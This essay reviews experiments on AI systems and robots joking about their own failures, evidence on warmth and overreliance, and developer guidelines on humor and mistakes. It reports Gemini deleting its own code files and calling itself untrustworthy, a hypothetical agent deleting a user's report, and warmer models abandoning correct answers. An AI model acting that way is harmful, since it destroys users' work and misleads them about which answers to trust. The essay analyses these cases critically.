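A joke after a failure may win more forgiveness from people using a machine for fun than from people who need to get something done. Yu, Deng and Cao tested this in three studies of imagined scenarios with 780 people, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. They defined humorous replies as self-deprecating. According to a software vendor's summary of the paper, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, people seeking enjoyment forgave a service robot more when it joked, because it seemed warmer. People with a practical purpose forgave it more when it didn't joke, because it seemed more competent.

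The second half of that result conflicts with the Xiao Mei experiments, in which the joke made the AI seem more intelligent. This may be because shopping for virtual reality glasses or chocolate counts as fun, but asking for directions in a mall sounds fairly practical. The non-humorous replies may also have differed between the studies. A practical customer would probably find a robot more competent if it dealt with the problem directly than if it only said it hoped to help next time.

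Yu and colleagues also found that the kind of relationship people expect to have with an AI matters. Some see it as a transaction, and others as closer to a friendship. OwnYourAI recommends jokes for customers who want both enjoyment and a friendly relationship. Similarly, in the survey of robot apologies described in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, which didn't involve humor, people who valued the relationship side of service responded best to an apology.

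A user's purpose is harder to infer in real life than in an experiment, where researchers can simply assign it. A traveler asking about a museum is presumably on vacation and wants to have a good time. But if the last entry is in twenty minutes, the same traveler has a practical purpose and no time for jokes.

The effect of a joke also depends on how the machine comes across. In *Polite or playful?*, Cho, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran three online experiments with imagined service robots that seemed either warm or competent. After a failure, the robot gave a polite or a humorous apology, and people reported how likely they were to complain about it to others. Humorous apologies reduced that likelihood more when the robot seemed warm, and polite apologies did so when it seemed competent. Mismatched apologies surprised people and made them more likely to complain. After severe failures, polite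 apologies worked better for both kinds of robot.

Cho and colleagues' result counts against the idea that jokes help most when a machine is otherwise curt. In their experiments, the robots whose jokes didn't backfire were the ones that already seemed friendly. A formal assistant that suddenly makes fun of itself after an error may just seem strange. In their abstract, they describe the apologies as humorous without specifying self-deprecation, so the effect might differ for jokes that admit a fault.

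Reducing complaints to others is also a questionable goal. A customer who tells friends that a robot sends people to the wrong place helps them judge when to trust it. If a joke stops that customer from mentioning the fault, the company benefits, but the robot will misdirect other customers too.

In *Who's Laughing NAO?* (2022), Green and colleagues studied a robot working with people on a task. Ushijima, Satake and Kanda (2024) report in *Predicting humor effectiveness of robots for human line cutting* that when the robot failed, using humor reduced the damage to its perceived warmth and competence, and to its standing as a teammate. They don't specify whether the robot joked about itself. The competence result agrees with the Xiao Mei experiments. The robot was also a partner in a shared task, which is closer than a shop assistant to how many people now use AI.

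| Experiments | Kind of humor | Sample and setting | Compared with | Effect of humor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Impact of AI's Response Method on Service Recovery Satisfaction* | Self-deprecating | 522 people in three experiments, imagined failures | Short plain apology | More satisfaction, except after the mall robot's outcome failure |
| Xie and colleagues | Self-deprecating or friendly | 1,919 people in four experiments, chatbots | No humor | More forgiveness, except after severe failures |
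| Yu, Deng and Cao | Self-deprecating | 780 people in three studies, service robots | Reply without humor | More forgiveness from people seeking enjoyment, less from practical ones |
| Seo | Lighter tone and text laughter | 138 people, working test chatbot | Courteous apology | Less sincerity, satisfaction and intention to return |
| Yang and colleagues | Described only as humorous | Service robots, minor and severe failures | Rational reply | Better evaluations after minor failures, worse after severe ones |
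| Cho and colleagues | Described only as humorous | Three online experiments, service robots | Polite apology | Fewer complaints to others about warm robots, unless the failure was severe |
| Green and colleagues | Described only as humorous | Robot teammate that failed at a task | Failure without humor | Less damage to warmth, competence and standing as a teammate |

The severity of the failure has the most consistent effect. In every set of experiments that varied it, a joke lost its advantage or did harm when the failure was serious. The evidence on the user's purpose and the robot's manner comes from fewer teams, and nobody has tested all of these conditions together. It therefore isn't clear whether a warm robot could joke about a lost suitcase with a customer on vacation, though it probably shouldn't.

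### Whether the machine earned the forgiveness

A customer may forgive a failure without getting what they asked for. Critics of self-deprecating jokes object to forgiveness that the machine hasn't earned, and the most obvious way to earn it is to correct the error. Most of these experiments varied what the machine said but left out whether it corrected the error.

The mall robot study comes closest to separating the two. A joke raised satisfaction after the process failure, where the robot had taken the customer to the right store before joking. The joke made no detectable difference after the outcome failure, where the robot had sent the customer to the wrong place and offered no correction. Taken alone, this suggests that a joke can't win forgiveness from customers who still haven't got what they wanted.

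The other two experiments are evidence against that conclusion. Neither Xiao Mei, which was asked about glasses, nor the chocolate chatbot ever gave the right answer, yet people were more satisfied when the chatbot joked. At least in the ratings, these are the clearest cases of what critics fear. Seo's chatbot didn't find out when the T-shirt would arrive either, but in that experiment it was the serious apology that helped.

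Both the joking and plain versions of Liu and colleagues' shopping chatbot repaired their errors. When both groups get the same correction, the extra goodwill in the joking group must come from the difference in wording. To find out how much the repair matters, researchers would need to vary the joke and the repair separately and see whether a joke adds as much forgiveness when the machine leaves the error uncorrected.

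*Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) describes a study of robots' serious responses to failure, in which people reported more trust in a robot that attempted a repair than in one that did nothing, even if the repair was imperfect. Trust was also higher after a detailed explanation of the failure than after a general acknowledgment. Xiao Mei's joke was a general acknowledgment, since "Not intelligent at all" doesn't explain why the answer about the glasses was wrong.

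*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which robots that apologized were more likable, while those that also said how they would fix the error seemed more capable. Like Xiao Mei's joke, a plan can make a machine seem more competent, but it gives the user a better reason to think so. If the museum assistant writes that it will look up this month's hours on the museum's own page, the traveler can check whether it does, whereas a joke gives them nothing to check.

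A broken promise may damage trust more than no reply. In another experiment in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, when a robot made a promise after a failure and then failed again, trust fell further than when it had not responded to its failure. A chatbot that jokes about getting new glasses is also, in a way, promising to do better, and customers might remember this when it shows them the wrong shirt again. But they may not take the promise seriously enough to feel let down. Service-recovery experiments that stop after a single reply can't show which happens.

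Some users excuse a machine's failures rather than forgive them. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, an interview study of people with AI companions, found that they rarely talked about forgiveness. One of them, Sabrina, didn't mind when ChatGPT forgot something, because she knew the limits of its memory and could usually tell why it had forgotten. She was less lenient when her husband forgot something, because she assumed he hadn't been paying attention.

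Sabrina is lenient because she knows about a particular limit, and she can still trust the system with whatever it does remember. A joke could help other users understand the limit as she does, if it named the actual limit. An assistant that had lost track of an earlier conversation might write, "That was in another chat, and I've never met the version of me you told. Could you paste it in here?" The user learns why the assistant forgot and how to get around it. That explanation is a reason to excuse the lapse, and it would be just as good a reason without the joke.

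## Whether jokes change when people rely on a machine

Forgiveness scores can't show whether a joke makes people careless. Neither can trust questionnaires, because people's ratings of a machine can differ from what they do with its answers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but their donations did not differ detectably whether they got advice from an AI, a person or no one. In a small pilot by Heron and Lau (2026), *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, people reported more trust in a robot that offered encouragement and help unprompted, but they were no better at solving puzzles with it.

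Even observed behavior can mislead if researchers don't separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gets 80 of 100 answers right, and a joke lowers the number people accept from 90 to 80. The joke has made people better judges if the ten extra answers they reject are all wrong, and worse if they are all right, but the overall acceptance rate is the same in both cases.

In *The Decision to Verify*, people with more trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects canceled out when the researchers combined all the answers, so trust seemed not to matter. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) similarly found the most overreliance among people with high trust and the most underreliance among people with low trust. Explanations can also make people accept more of both correct and incorrect answers, according to research described in *Is That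 Clear?* (2026), so a rise in acceptance isn't necessarily an improvement.

### A joking robot and three cards

Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya (2023), in *Is a humorous robot more trustworthy?*, tested whether people would follow a joking robot's advice. They had 40 people in Krakow play a version of Three-card Monte, a game of finding one card among three, with the robot NAO as a teammate. Before the game, NAO told two jokes to half of them and talked about the weather to the other half. Both jokes were Polish wordplay. In one, a flying cat is called "kotlecik", a word for a small cutlet that sounds like "cat" and "flies" run together.

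The experimenter then showed each participant two black cards and a red one, shuffled them behind her back and laid them face down. The participant guessed which card was red, NAO suggested a different one, and the participant made a final choice. If a participant asked NAO for a reason, it said its suggestion was based on intuition.

Sixteen of the 20 people who had heard about the weather followed the robot, compared with 13 of the 20 who had heard jokes. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.288). The statistical test compared how many people changed their choice, so the 16 may include two people who switched to the third card, which neither they nor the robot had picked. Without them, the counts would be 14 and 13.

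If the published figures are correct, a standard calculation puts the effect of the puns somewhere between a 40-point drop and a 12-point rise in the share of people following the robot. The experiment is decent evidence that a couple of puns don't make people much more obedient, but it can't rule out a modest effect in either direction. Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya would have needed about 270 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

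Even with a larger sample, the study wouldn't have tested calibration. NAO had no more information than the player, so its card was no more likely to be red than the player's. The researchers intended this, so that people would have no rational reason to trust the robot's ability. Players also lost nothing by following NAO, since everyone got a sweet whichever card they turned over. And NAO's pun about a cutlet wasn't about anything a robot does badly. The closest it came to self-deprecation was a remark that it couldn't have any sweets because it was on a diet.

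On the questionnaire, people who had heard jokes rated their trust in NAO at 5.34 on a scale from 0 to 7, against 5.12 for the others, although fewer of them followed its advice in the card game. Neither difference was statistically significant, and people's ratings did not predict whether they had followed the robot. The result is weak evidence against the critics' fear that humor makes people compliant, but it doesn't show whether a joke about a real limit works as a warning.

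### Small talk, manners and friendship

Several experiments have tested whether other kinds of friendliness help a machine keep its influence when it makes mistakes. This evidence is indirect because none of the machines made self-deprecating jokes.

Lucas, Boberg and colleagues (2018), in *Culture, Errors, and Rapport-building Dialogue in Social Agents*, analyzed data from 198 people in the United States and Japan. Participants ranked ten items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon, heard the robot NAO argue for a different order, and ranked them again. They later did the same for ten artworks in a burning museum. The researchers measured NAO's influence by how far people moved toward its ranking. Between the two tasks, some people had a friendly chat with NAO about music and travel, while others answered the same questions from a recorded voice. For half the participants, NAO then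 began to make errors about once in every two utterances, such as asking people to repeat themselves, answering the wrong question or falling silent.

These errors reduced the robot's influence on Americans only if they followed the friendly chat, and on Japanese participants only if there had been no chat. The overall pattern narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059), so the cultural difference may not be real. The researchers attribute the American result to the pleasant, faultless chat, which made the robot seem to work well for longer, so the errors were more disappointing.

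The timing of the chat seems to matter too. *Getting to Know Each Other* (2018), which supplied the American data, also included people who saw the robot make errors before the chat. For them, the chat helped the robot recover and increased its later influence. This result supports both the designers, who want users to stay engaged after a mistake, and the critics, since the robot regained its influence by talking about music and travel.

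For the museum assistant, this suggests that a charming greeting could backfire after the first wrong answer, while a joke after the error could win back influence. A self-deprecating greeting might avoid the backlash if it lowered expectations. In a 2024 review, Lucas and colleagues similarly suggest that rapport-building talk could present a system as fallible. But the experiment measured the robot's influence regardless of whether that influence was deserved. The robot's errors were slips in conversation, and people who stopped listening to it may have been ignoring good arguments.

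Politeness did less to preserve trust in a study by Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors*. They asked 59 engineering students in Israel to work with either a robot arm that fetched colored cubes or a mobile robot that collected letters from a maze. Each student tried polite and strict versions of one robot, with and without errors. When the arm worked correctly, the median trust rating was 5 out of 5 for both versions. When it made errors, the median fell to 2.5 for the strict version and 1.25 for the polite one, though that difference could be due to chance. When the mobile robot made errors, the median was 4 for both versions.

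This is evidence against the idea that a pleasant manner makes up for poor performance, which designers hope and critics fear. However, the polite arm let people choose a cube and then brought a different color, while the strict arm never offered a choice. Being asked and then ignored is annoying whatever the robot's manner. Kumar and colleagues also measured only ratings, not reliance, so a student who gave the polite robot a low score might have relied on it just as much.

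Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, did record behavior, and twice it did not match the ratings. They gave 132 students in Shanghai 100 virtual coins in each of seven rounds to invest in digital art on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. A research assistant typed Tobi's lines from a script. Tobi addressed half the students as "friend" and the other half as "Master". The researchers fixed the outcomes so that everyone lost money in rounds four and six.

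In the first round, students entrusted an average of 76 coins to the friend and 66 to the servant, although they rated their trust in the two about equally. After the first loss, the ratings differed, falling by 1.5 points out of 10 for the friend and 2.6 for the servant. But there was no detectable difference in how far students cut their investments or how quickly they raised them again. According to the paper's abstract, the friend was better at repairing trust, "as evidenced by relatively stable investment behaviors", but the paper's own statistical tests don't support this.

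The extra coins at the start are the better evidence for critics, because a friendlier manner increased reliance before Tobi had shown any ability. But being called "Master" by a chatbot may simply put people off, and without a neutral version there is no way to tell. The smaller drop in ratings would have counted as a success in a study of forgiveness, but students' investments showed no similar effect.

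### Warmth and wrong answers from language models

The most relevant evidence on language models comes from *The Decision to Verify*, whose experiment separated right answers from wrong ones. In it, 199 people were asked six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. Everyone saw a chatbot's answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. A neutral chatbot gave the answer plainly, while a warm one gave the same information with emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and closed by offering to explore the topic further. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

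People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral one's (p = 0.030). The odds of agreeing were about twice as high with the warm chatbot, after adjusting for factors such as people's general trust in chatbots. Someone who would have accepted half of the neutral chatbot's wrong answers would accept about two thirds of the warm one's. This is the clearest support so far for the critics' view that a pleasant manner can increase overreliance.

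The paper emphasizes wrong answers, but the estimated effect of warmth on agreement with right answers was nearly the same and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. That would increase overreliance and reduce underreliance, so whether people were better off would depend on how often the chatbot was right.

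Warmth also had no detectable effect on accuracy, even when the chatbot was wrong. A person who rejected the chatbot's mistake could still answer incorrectly, because each question had two other wrong options. Warmth didn't detectably change whether people checked, either. Checking was mostly a matter of habit, as 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

The same researchers found no such effect in a larger experiment. In *Personalized to Persuade*, 407 people in Britain read about a fictional city planning flood barriers and decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Between 54 and 60 percent of those who had approved the budget changed their minds, and warmth made no detectable difference. On its own, warmth made the assistant less persuasive, reducing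 the shift in people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers suggest that emojis may have made the assistant look less competent, and jokes could do the same.

The budget had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone relied on the assistant too much. It does make it harder to believe that warmth generally increases reliance. Unlike the trivia experiment, which paid people for right answers, this one gave participants nothing to lose if they made a bad decision about an imaginary flood. The trivia questions also probably left people less sure of themselves, which is when warmth seems to matter most.

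Neither experiment tested humor. "Amazing question!" flatters the user, while a self-deprecating joke mocks the assistant, so the two could affect reliance differently even if both seem friendly. If a joke works like the emojis, the critics are right to worry. If people also take it as a comment on the assistant's ability, they might agree with its answers less often, and whether that helps would again depend on which answers they reject.

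### When a warmer model is also less accurate

A friendly style can change the substance of a model's answers. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations to be warmer while keeping their content. They then trained five language models from 2024 on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

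The warm models made more errors on all four tests. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 4.9 points on trivia and 7.4 points on average. When users stated a false belief along with the question, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points. Two models trained to be cold did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that the warmth caused the extra errors, not the additional training. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. Scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

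This strengthens the critics' case, because a warm style could both raise users' acceptance of answers and make those answers less reliable. Suppose a neutral assistant gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and users accept half of those. If a warmer version gets 27 wrong and users accept 60 percent of them, users believe about 16 errors instead of 10. More than half of that increase would occur even if users still accepted only half of the wrong answers.

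Newer models may not have this weakness, and Ibrahim and colleagues trained for empathy, not humor. A model trained to joke about its mistakes could still develop the related fault of giving up correct answers when users dispute them. Suppose the museum is open on Mondays and the traveler insists that it isn't. The assistant might agree and make its joke about the sign on the door. Developers can test for this fairly easily by having users contradict correct answers and counting how often the model abandons them.

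### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have had a machine make self-deprecating jokes and also recorded which of its right and wrong answers people accepted. Such an experiment is feasible, and existing studies already contain most of what it would need.

Participants could plan visits to a city with the help of an assistant that answers 50 questions per session, ten of them wrongly. The answers would be identical for everyone. What differs is a sentence that some groups see after certain answers:

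- a self-deprecating joke about a real limit ("I've never seen the sign on the door")
- a joke of similar length and quality about something else, such as the city's pigeons
- a plain warning ("I may be wrong about these hours")
- nothing

Comparing the two kinds of joke would show whether a joke's content matters or any joke puts people in the same mood. Comparing the self-deprecating joke with the warning would show whether humor adds anything to a plain statement. Earlier experiments on chatbot apologies often compared a joke with a shorter or colder reply, so the warning should be as friendly as the joke.

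Each kind of sentence would need two versions that differ in placement. In one, the sentence appears with five of the ten wrong answers and four of the 40 right ones, so it gives information about which answers are likely to be wrong. In the other, the same nine sentences are placed at random, which would put about two on wrong answers and seven on right ones. The random version is needed because even randomly placed hedges made people more accurate in Kim and colleagues' experiment with medical questions. If random jokes worked as well as well-placed ones, their value would come from making people more alert. Adding a group that sees none of these sentences makes seven groups.

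For every answer, the researchers would record whether participants accept it, whether they open the museum's own page, and whether their final decision is right. Checking should take some time, as it does in life, and participants should earn money for correct plans. Otherwise many would check everything or nothing, as most people did in *The Decision to Verify*, and a joke could do little to change their behavior. Asking participants whether they felt manipulated could not replace these measures, because people in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* rated advisers who flattered and agreed with them as less manipulative.

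The assistant should also hold a real conversation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that conversations with a language model were substantially more persuasive than fixed hints, so a joke may affect users differently in a chat than on a static page. The study followed people over a series of questions, with advisers that were always right, right half the time or always wrong. It also compared people who learned the correct answers with people who didn't. The travel experiment could make the same comparison, because a user who never finds out about an error can't learn what the jokes mean.

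Several sessions over a few weeks would show whether people learn to use the jokes or to ignore them. In the last session, the researchers could remove the jokes. People who had learned that the assistant is weak on opening hours would still check those answers, while people who had only reacted to each joke would stop.

The critics' argument is mostly about what happens after an error, so each session should also have the participant find and report a mistake. The assistant would correct it in the same words for everyone and then add a joke, a warning or nothing. The study would measure whether the participant checks the next answer, which is the question about the restaurant.

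| Outcome, compared with no added sentence | If jokes mainly make the assistant pleasant | If jokes work as warnings | If jokes disarm users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | About the same | Fewer, when jokes come with likely errors | More |
| Right answers accepted | About the same | About the same | The same or more |
| Checking | About the same | More after answers with jokes | Less, especially after a correction |
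| Self-deprecating joke against unrelated joke | Similar, or self-deprecation is better liked | Self-deprecation catches more errors | Both reduce checking |
| Later sessions | More people return | People learn which topics to check | People return but catch no more errors |

The warning view involves the riskiest prediction, because users must catch more errors with its jokes than with unrelated jokes, and at least as many as with a plain warning. If they catch more with the plain warning, a developer who cares about calibration has no reason to prefer the joke, unless so many people abandon the assistant with warnings that they end up worse informed. The designers' view is compatible with almost any result on reliance as long as people come back, though their success would be hard to defend if users accepted more errors. Critics would lose their main argument if people checked the restaurant's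 hours just as often after a joke.

If each person judged a single wrong answer, the experiment would need nearly 400 people in each group to detect a fall in acceptance from 60 to 50 percent. Having each person judge many answers would reduce that number, but not in proportion, because people who never check would behave the same way every time. A company with millions of users could easily run an experiment of this size, provided the participants consented and the planted errors caused them no harm or inconvenience.

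## How guidelines for an assistant's character should treat jokes about itself

Assistants already joke with users, so their developers have to decide what to allow before better experiments are available. Some developers publish character guidelines, which describe how an assistant should speak and behave. The guidelines from OpenAI and Anthropic cover honesty and mistakes at length, but developers still have to work out when an assistant may joke about its own errors.

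### What OpenAI asks of its models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec, encourages "context-appropriate humor" and an assistant that doesn't take itself too seriously, adding, "it's a matrix of numbers, after all!" (OpenAI, 2025). That remark is a self-deprecating joke, but it doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

In one of the Spec's examples, a user who feels a bit sad asks how the assistant is doing. In the reply that OpenAI rejects, the assistant jokes that cosmic rays have been flipping its bits and getting it down. OpenAI's stated objection is that the assistant pretends to have feelings. In the approved reply, the assistant says it is "chugging along as always" and turns to the user's mood. That is also a mild joke about being a machine, so OpenAI evidently doesn't object to such jokes. It would probably object to the shopping chatbot that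 claimed to have worked until it had a fever.

Other parts of the Spec limit what a joke can replace. After a significant error, the assistant should try to acknowledge it immediately, then correct course or ask for guidance. It should express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should change what the user does, and be more explicit when a wrong answer could do serious harm. The suggested wording is plain, such as "I think" or "If my information is up to date". OpenAI also wants humility that doesn't downplay the assistant's abilities, which is a reason to avoid jokes about limits it no longer has.

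By default, the assistant must not mislead users, even with white lies. It may say untrue things when a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth, as in fiction. By that standard, the shopping chatbot's line about needing a better camera isn't a lie, though it can still mislead users.

OpenAI also forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own", including through psychological manipulation. A joke meant to stop a complaint might count as steering, unlike one that only cheers someone up, but the agenda would usually belong to the company running the chatbot. OpenAI addresses that case with a separate commitment not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

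The Spec's sections on honesty, errors and style contain no rule about jokes on the assistant's own mistakes, but they do give an order of priority. The encouragement of humor is a "guideline", the weakest kind of instruction, which the context alone can override. The instruction to acknowledge errors ranks higher, so the assistant should leave out a joke that would delay or obscure the admission. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" in August 2026.

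### What Anthropic and Microsoft ask

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, gives more guidance on the attitude behind a joke. Anthropic doesn't want the psychological security of its assistant, Claude, to depend on approval, good performance or avoiding mistakes. It wants Claude to take responsibility for its errors without punishing itself. Anthropic says it uses human terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" partly because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts learned from human text.

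This fits the distinction between self-deprecating and self-defeating humor. Developers can apply that distinction by looking at the reply, without settling whether Claude feels secure. Claude asks something of the traveler when it says "Please don't replace me", but not when it says "I missed the sign on the door".

Anthropic also rules out white lies and manipulation, and suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. An assistant could easily admit that it joked to lighten the mood, but it would have a harder time admitting that it joked so the customer wouldn't ask for a refund. The passages on mistakes don't mention jokes, so these examples apply the general rule.

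Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is newer and still a draft, which the company opened to public consultation in September. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, called it a constitution of sorts for future models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long, focuses on human control and is meant to guide development from 2027.

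THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Putting human control first suggests a reason for caution about jokes when an assistant can act on someone's computer, because a user who has just laughed off a mistake may be slower to take away its permissions. It doesn't settle whether an assistant may be funny.

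### When Gemini called itself a disgrace

PC Gamer's *Google's Gemini AI tells a Redditor it's cautiously optimistic* describes a 2025 session in which Google's assistant Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a bug in a user's code. Gemini announced a "complete and total mental breakdown" and called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species and eventually "all possible and impossible universes". It then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

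A similar case had appeared in June. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself* reports that Gemini called itself a fool, wrote that it could no longer be trusted, and deleted the code files it had created. TechRadar's *Google Gemini has started spiraling into infinite loops of self-loathing* quotes Gemini telling a user "I quit" and recommending "a more competent assistant".

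Gemini gave no sign that it was joking, although plenty of people presumably laughed at this and the leap from one planet to impossible universes looks like comic exaggeration. It didn't undercut the exaggeration or go back to the bug, and it repeated the same line 86 times, which someone telling a joke wouldn't do. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug" on August 7 and made the only clear joke in the episode, adding that Gemini was "not having that bad of a day".

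A rule about jokes would therefore not have addressed the problem. Guidelines need a separate rule that an assistant which keeps failing should describe the failure once, list what it has tried, and then stop or ask for help. OpenAI comes close to this by asking for only one apology per context.

Gemini's self-criticism was also a poor guide to when to trust it. A programmer needs to know which changes are faulty, and "I can no longer be trusted" applies equally to the good ones. A programmer who believed it might throw away working code, though in the June case Gemini didn't leave the programmer that choice.

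### Five cases for a rule to handle

A rule that works for the museum assistant may fail elsewhere, so it helps to have some harder cases:

- **A greeting.** A museum assistant opens with "I'm your guide, though I've never been inside a museum."
- **An invented citation.** A student can't find an article that the assistant cited, because it doesn't exist. The assistant could say that it reviewed the article before anyone had written it.
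- **A wrong medicine dose.** A parent notices that the assistant gave the adult dose for a child. It could joke that it was never good with small numbers.
- **A deleted file.** An agent, meaning an assistant that carries out tasks by itself, deletes a report when someone asks it to clean up their desktop. It could say that it took "clean" rather literally.
- **A roast.** A user asks the assistant to make fun of itself. It could reply that it has read every book on swimming and would still sink.

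The medicine and desktop cases resemble two of OpenAI's examples of risk. OpenAI uses wrong dosages to illustrate a mistake in carrying out a task, and the emptied desktop to illustrate misunderstanding the task.

### Five possible rules

The simplest rule is to ban jokes about the assistant's errors, so that the assistant doesn't have to guess how much harm an error has done. But a ban gives up the goodwill a joke can earn after a minor mistake, such as the higher satisfaction among shoppers in Liu and colleagues' study. A friendly correction might earn much of that goodwill anyway, since the courteous apology in Seo's experiment produced more satisfaction than the humorous one.

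A looser rule would allow a joke only after the assistant has stated and corrected the error. Users would then get what they need first and have a reason to forgive the assistant. But a joke can weaken the admission that came before it, as it did for Bitterly and Schweitzer's job candidates. Some errors also can't be corrected, such as deleting a file that has no backup.

Allowing jokes only about real limits is the best rule for trust calibration, at least in theory. It excludes jokes about imaginary cameras and gives users some chance of learning where the assistant fails. It also takes the most work, because the developer has to keep the list of limits current. And an assistant that doesn't know why it made a mistake can't be sure that its joke names the real cause.

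Another option is to let the user set the tone. OpenAI does something similar with greetings, where a plain "Hello" gets a professional reply and "yooooooooo" gets "Yo!" Someone who jokes first has shown they're open to humor. But people also joke when they're frightened or furious, and a parent who writes "great, guess I've poisoned my kid lol" is not inviting a joke. The rule would also exclude the tense conversations in which Liu and colleagues' participants thought jokes helped most.

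Finally, developers could leave the decision to operators, the companies that build products on their models. A bank or a games company knows its customers better than the model's developer does. However, operators benefit when customers complain less, so critics would trust them least with this decision. OpenAI gives operators considerable freedom. In one of its examples, a chatbot called Fred correctly follows an operator's instruction not to reveal which model it runs on. Anthropic lets operators adjust Claude's behavior but not turn Claude against users' basic interests, which would be a sensible limit on jokes too.

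The table applies each rule literally. It leaves out operator choice, since the answer would be whatever the operator decides.

| Case | Ban on jokes about errors | Only after correction | Only about real limits | Only if the user sets the tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Allowed | Allowed, since there is no error yet | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Invented citation | Not allowed | Allowed once the assistant withdraws it | Allowed if the joke is about inventing sources | Allowed if the student jokes first |
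| Wrong dose | Not allowed | Allowed once the assistant gives the right dose | Allowed if it really confuses doses | Allowed if the parent jokes first |
| Deleted file | Not allowed | Allowed once the file is back | Allowed if it really misreads such requests | Allowed if the owner jokes first |
| Roast | Allowed, but not about errors | Allowed, except about uncorrected errors | Allowed, but without invented flaws | Allowed |

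In the wrong-dose case, each of the looser rules would permit the assistant to joke to a parent whose child may have taken too much medicine. Any rule other than a ban therefore needs an exception for serious errors. The service-recovery experiments support that exception, at least for satisfaction, forgiveness and similar ratings.

### Where the three views agree and disagree

All three views reject the joke about the dose. Designers who want a pleasant assistant know that a frightened parent won't find the joke pleasant. People who support jokes as warnings wouldn't want one to obscure the correction, and critics would object to making a dangerous error seem minor. The assistant should say that the dose was wrong, ask whether the child has taken it, and, if so, tell the parent to contact a doctor or poison center. It shouldn't start joking later, even if the child turns out to be fine.

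All three groups also accept the roast, for different reasons. Designers like it because the user asked for entertainment. Critics have little to object to, since the user knows what the assistant is doing and why. Supporters of warnings don't expect much information from a roast, though they would prefer it not to repeat old claims that AI can't do arithmetic. Developers can allow invented flaws here because nobody expects a roast to be accurate, but the assistant should answer truthfully if the user asks whether one of the flaws is real.

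Designers, critics, and people who want the assistant to warn users first disagree over the greeting. Designers would keep the line about never having been inside a museum because it is friendly and doesn't cast doubt on the assistant's knowledge. A line that casts no doubt is useless as a warning, so people who want one would have the assistant say that it can't see whether a gallery closed early today. Critics could accept either line, provided the assistant doesn't then boast that it knows everything about art.

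They disagree more sharply about the invented citation. Designers would allow a joke once the assistant has admitted that the article doesn't exist and found a real one. Supporters of warnings would care most about whether the student now checks the other references, so they would want the assistant to say plainly that those may be wrong too. Critics would point out that "reviewed it before anyone had written it" makes a fabrication sound like an endearing habit. Critics have the better argument if the student has already handed in the essay. If the student is still collecting sources, they have lost a few minutes, and whether the joke is acceptable should depend on whether it makes students check less.

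If the agent can't restore the deleted file, nobody should want a joke. If it can, designers would probably accept "I took 'clean' rather literally", and supporters of warnings might like it too, since it describes the actual misunderstanding. A joke about how tidy the desktop looks would be worse, because it makes fun of the owner's loss rather than the agent's mistake.

Critics would still object to a joke after the agent has restored the file. People's reliance on an agent includes the permissions they give it, and the owner now has to decide whether it may delete things without asking. Some annoyance helps with that decision. The agent could address the objection by listing everything it deleted, offering to ask before future deletions, and leaving out the joke until the owner has answered. The joke will probably no longer be timely by then, but that is a small loss.

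A reasonable default would combine parts of several rules:

1. State the error and correct it, or say what can't be corrected.
2. Don't joke if the error could have caused real harm or loss, or if its cost is unclear.
3. Otherwise, allow one short joke that doesn't invent a cause or make it awkward to complain.
4. Let operators turn such jokes off, but not extend them to serious errors.

This default is stricter than it may look, since it would rule out the museum assistant's joke about the door sign unless the traveler had made clear that they were still at home. The assistant loses little by giving a friendly correction without the joke, and a joke could infuriate someone standing outside a locked museum, so the default makes sense here even though designers may find it excessive for a wrong opening time. It does not restrict the greeting or the roast, because neither involves an error.

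### Testing whether an assistant follows the rules

A model doesn't necessarily follow a published rule. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a target for training and evaluation.

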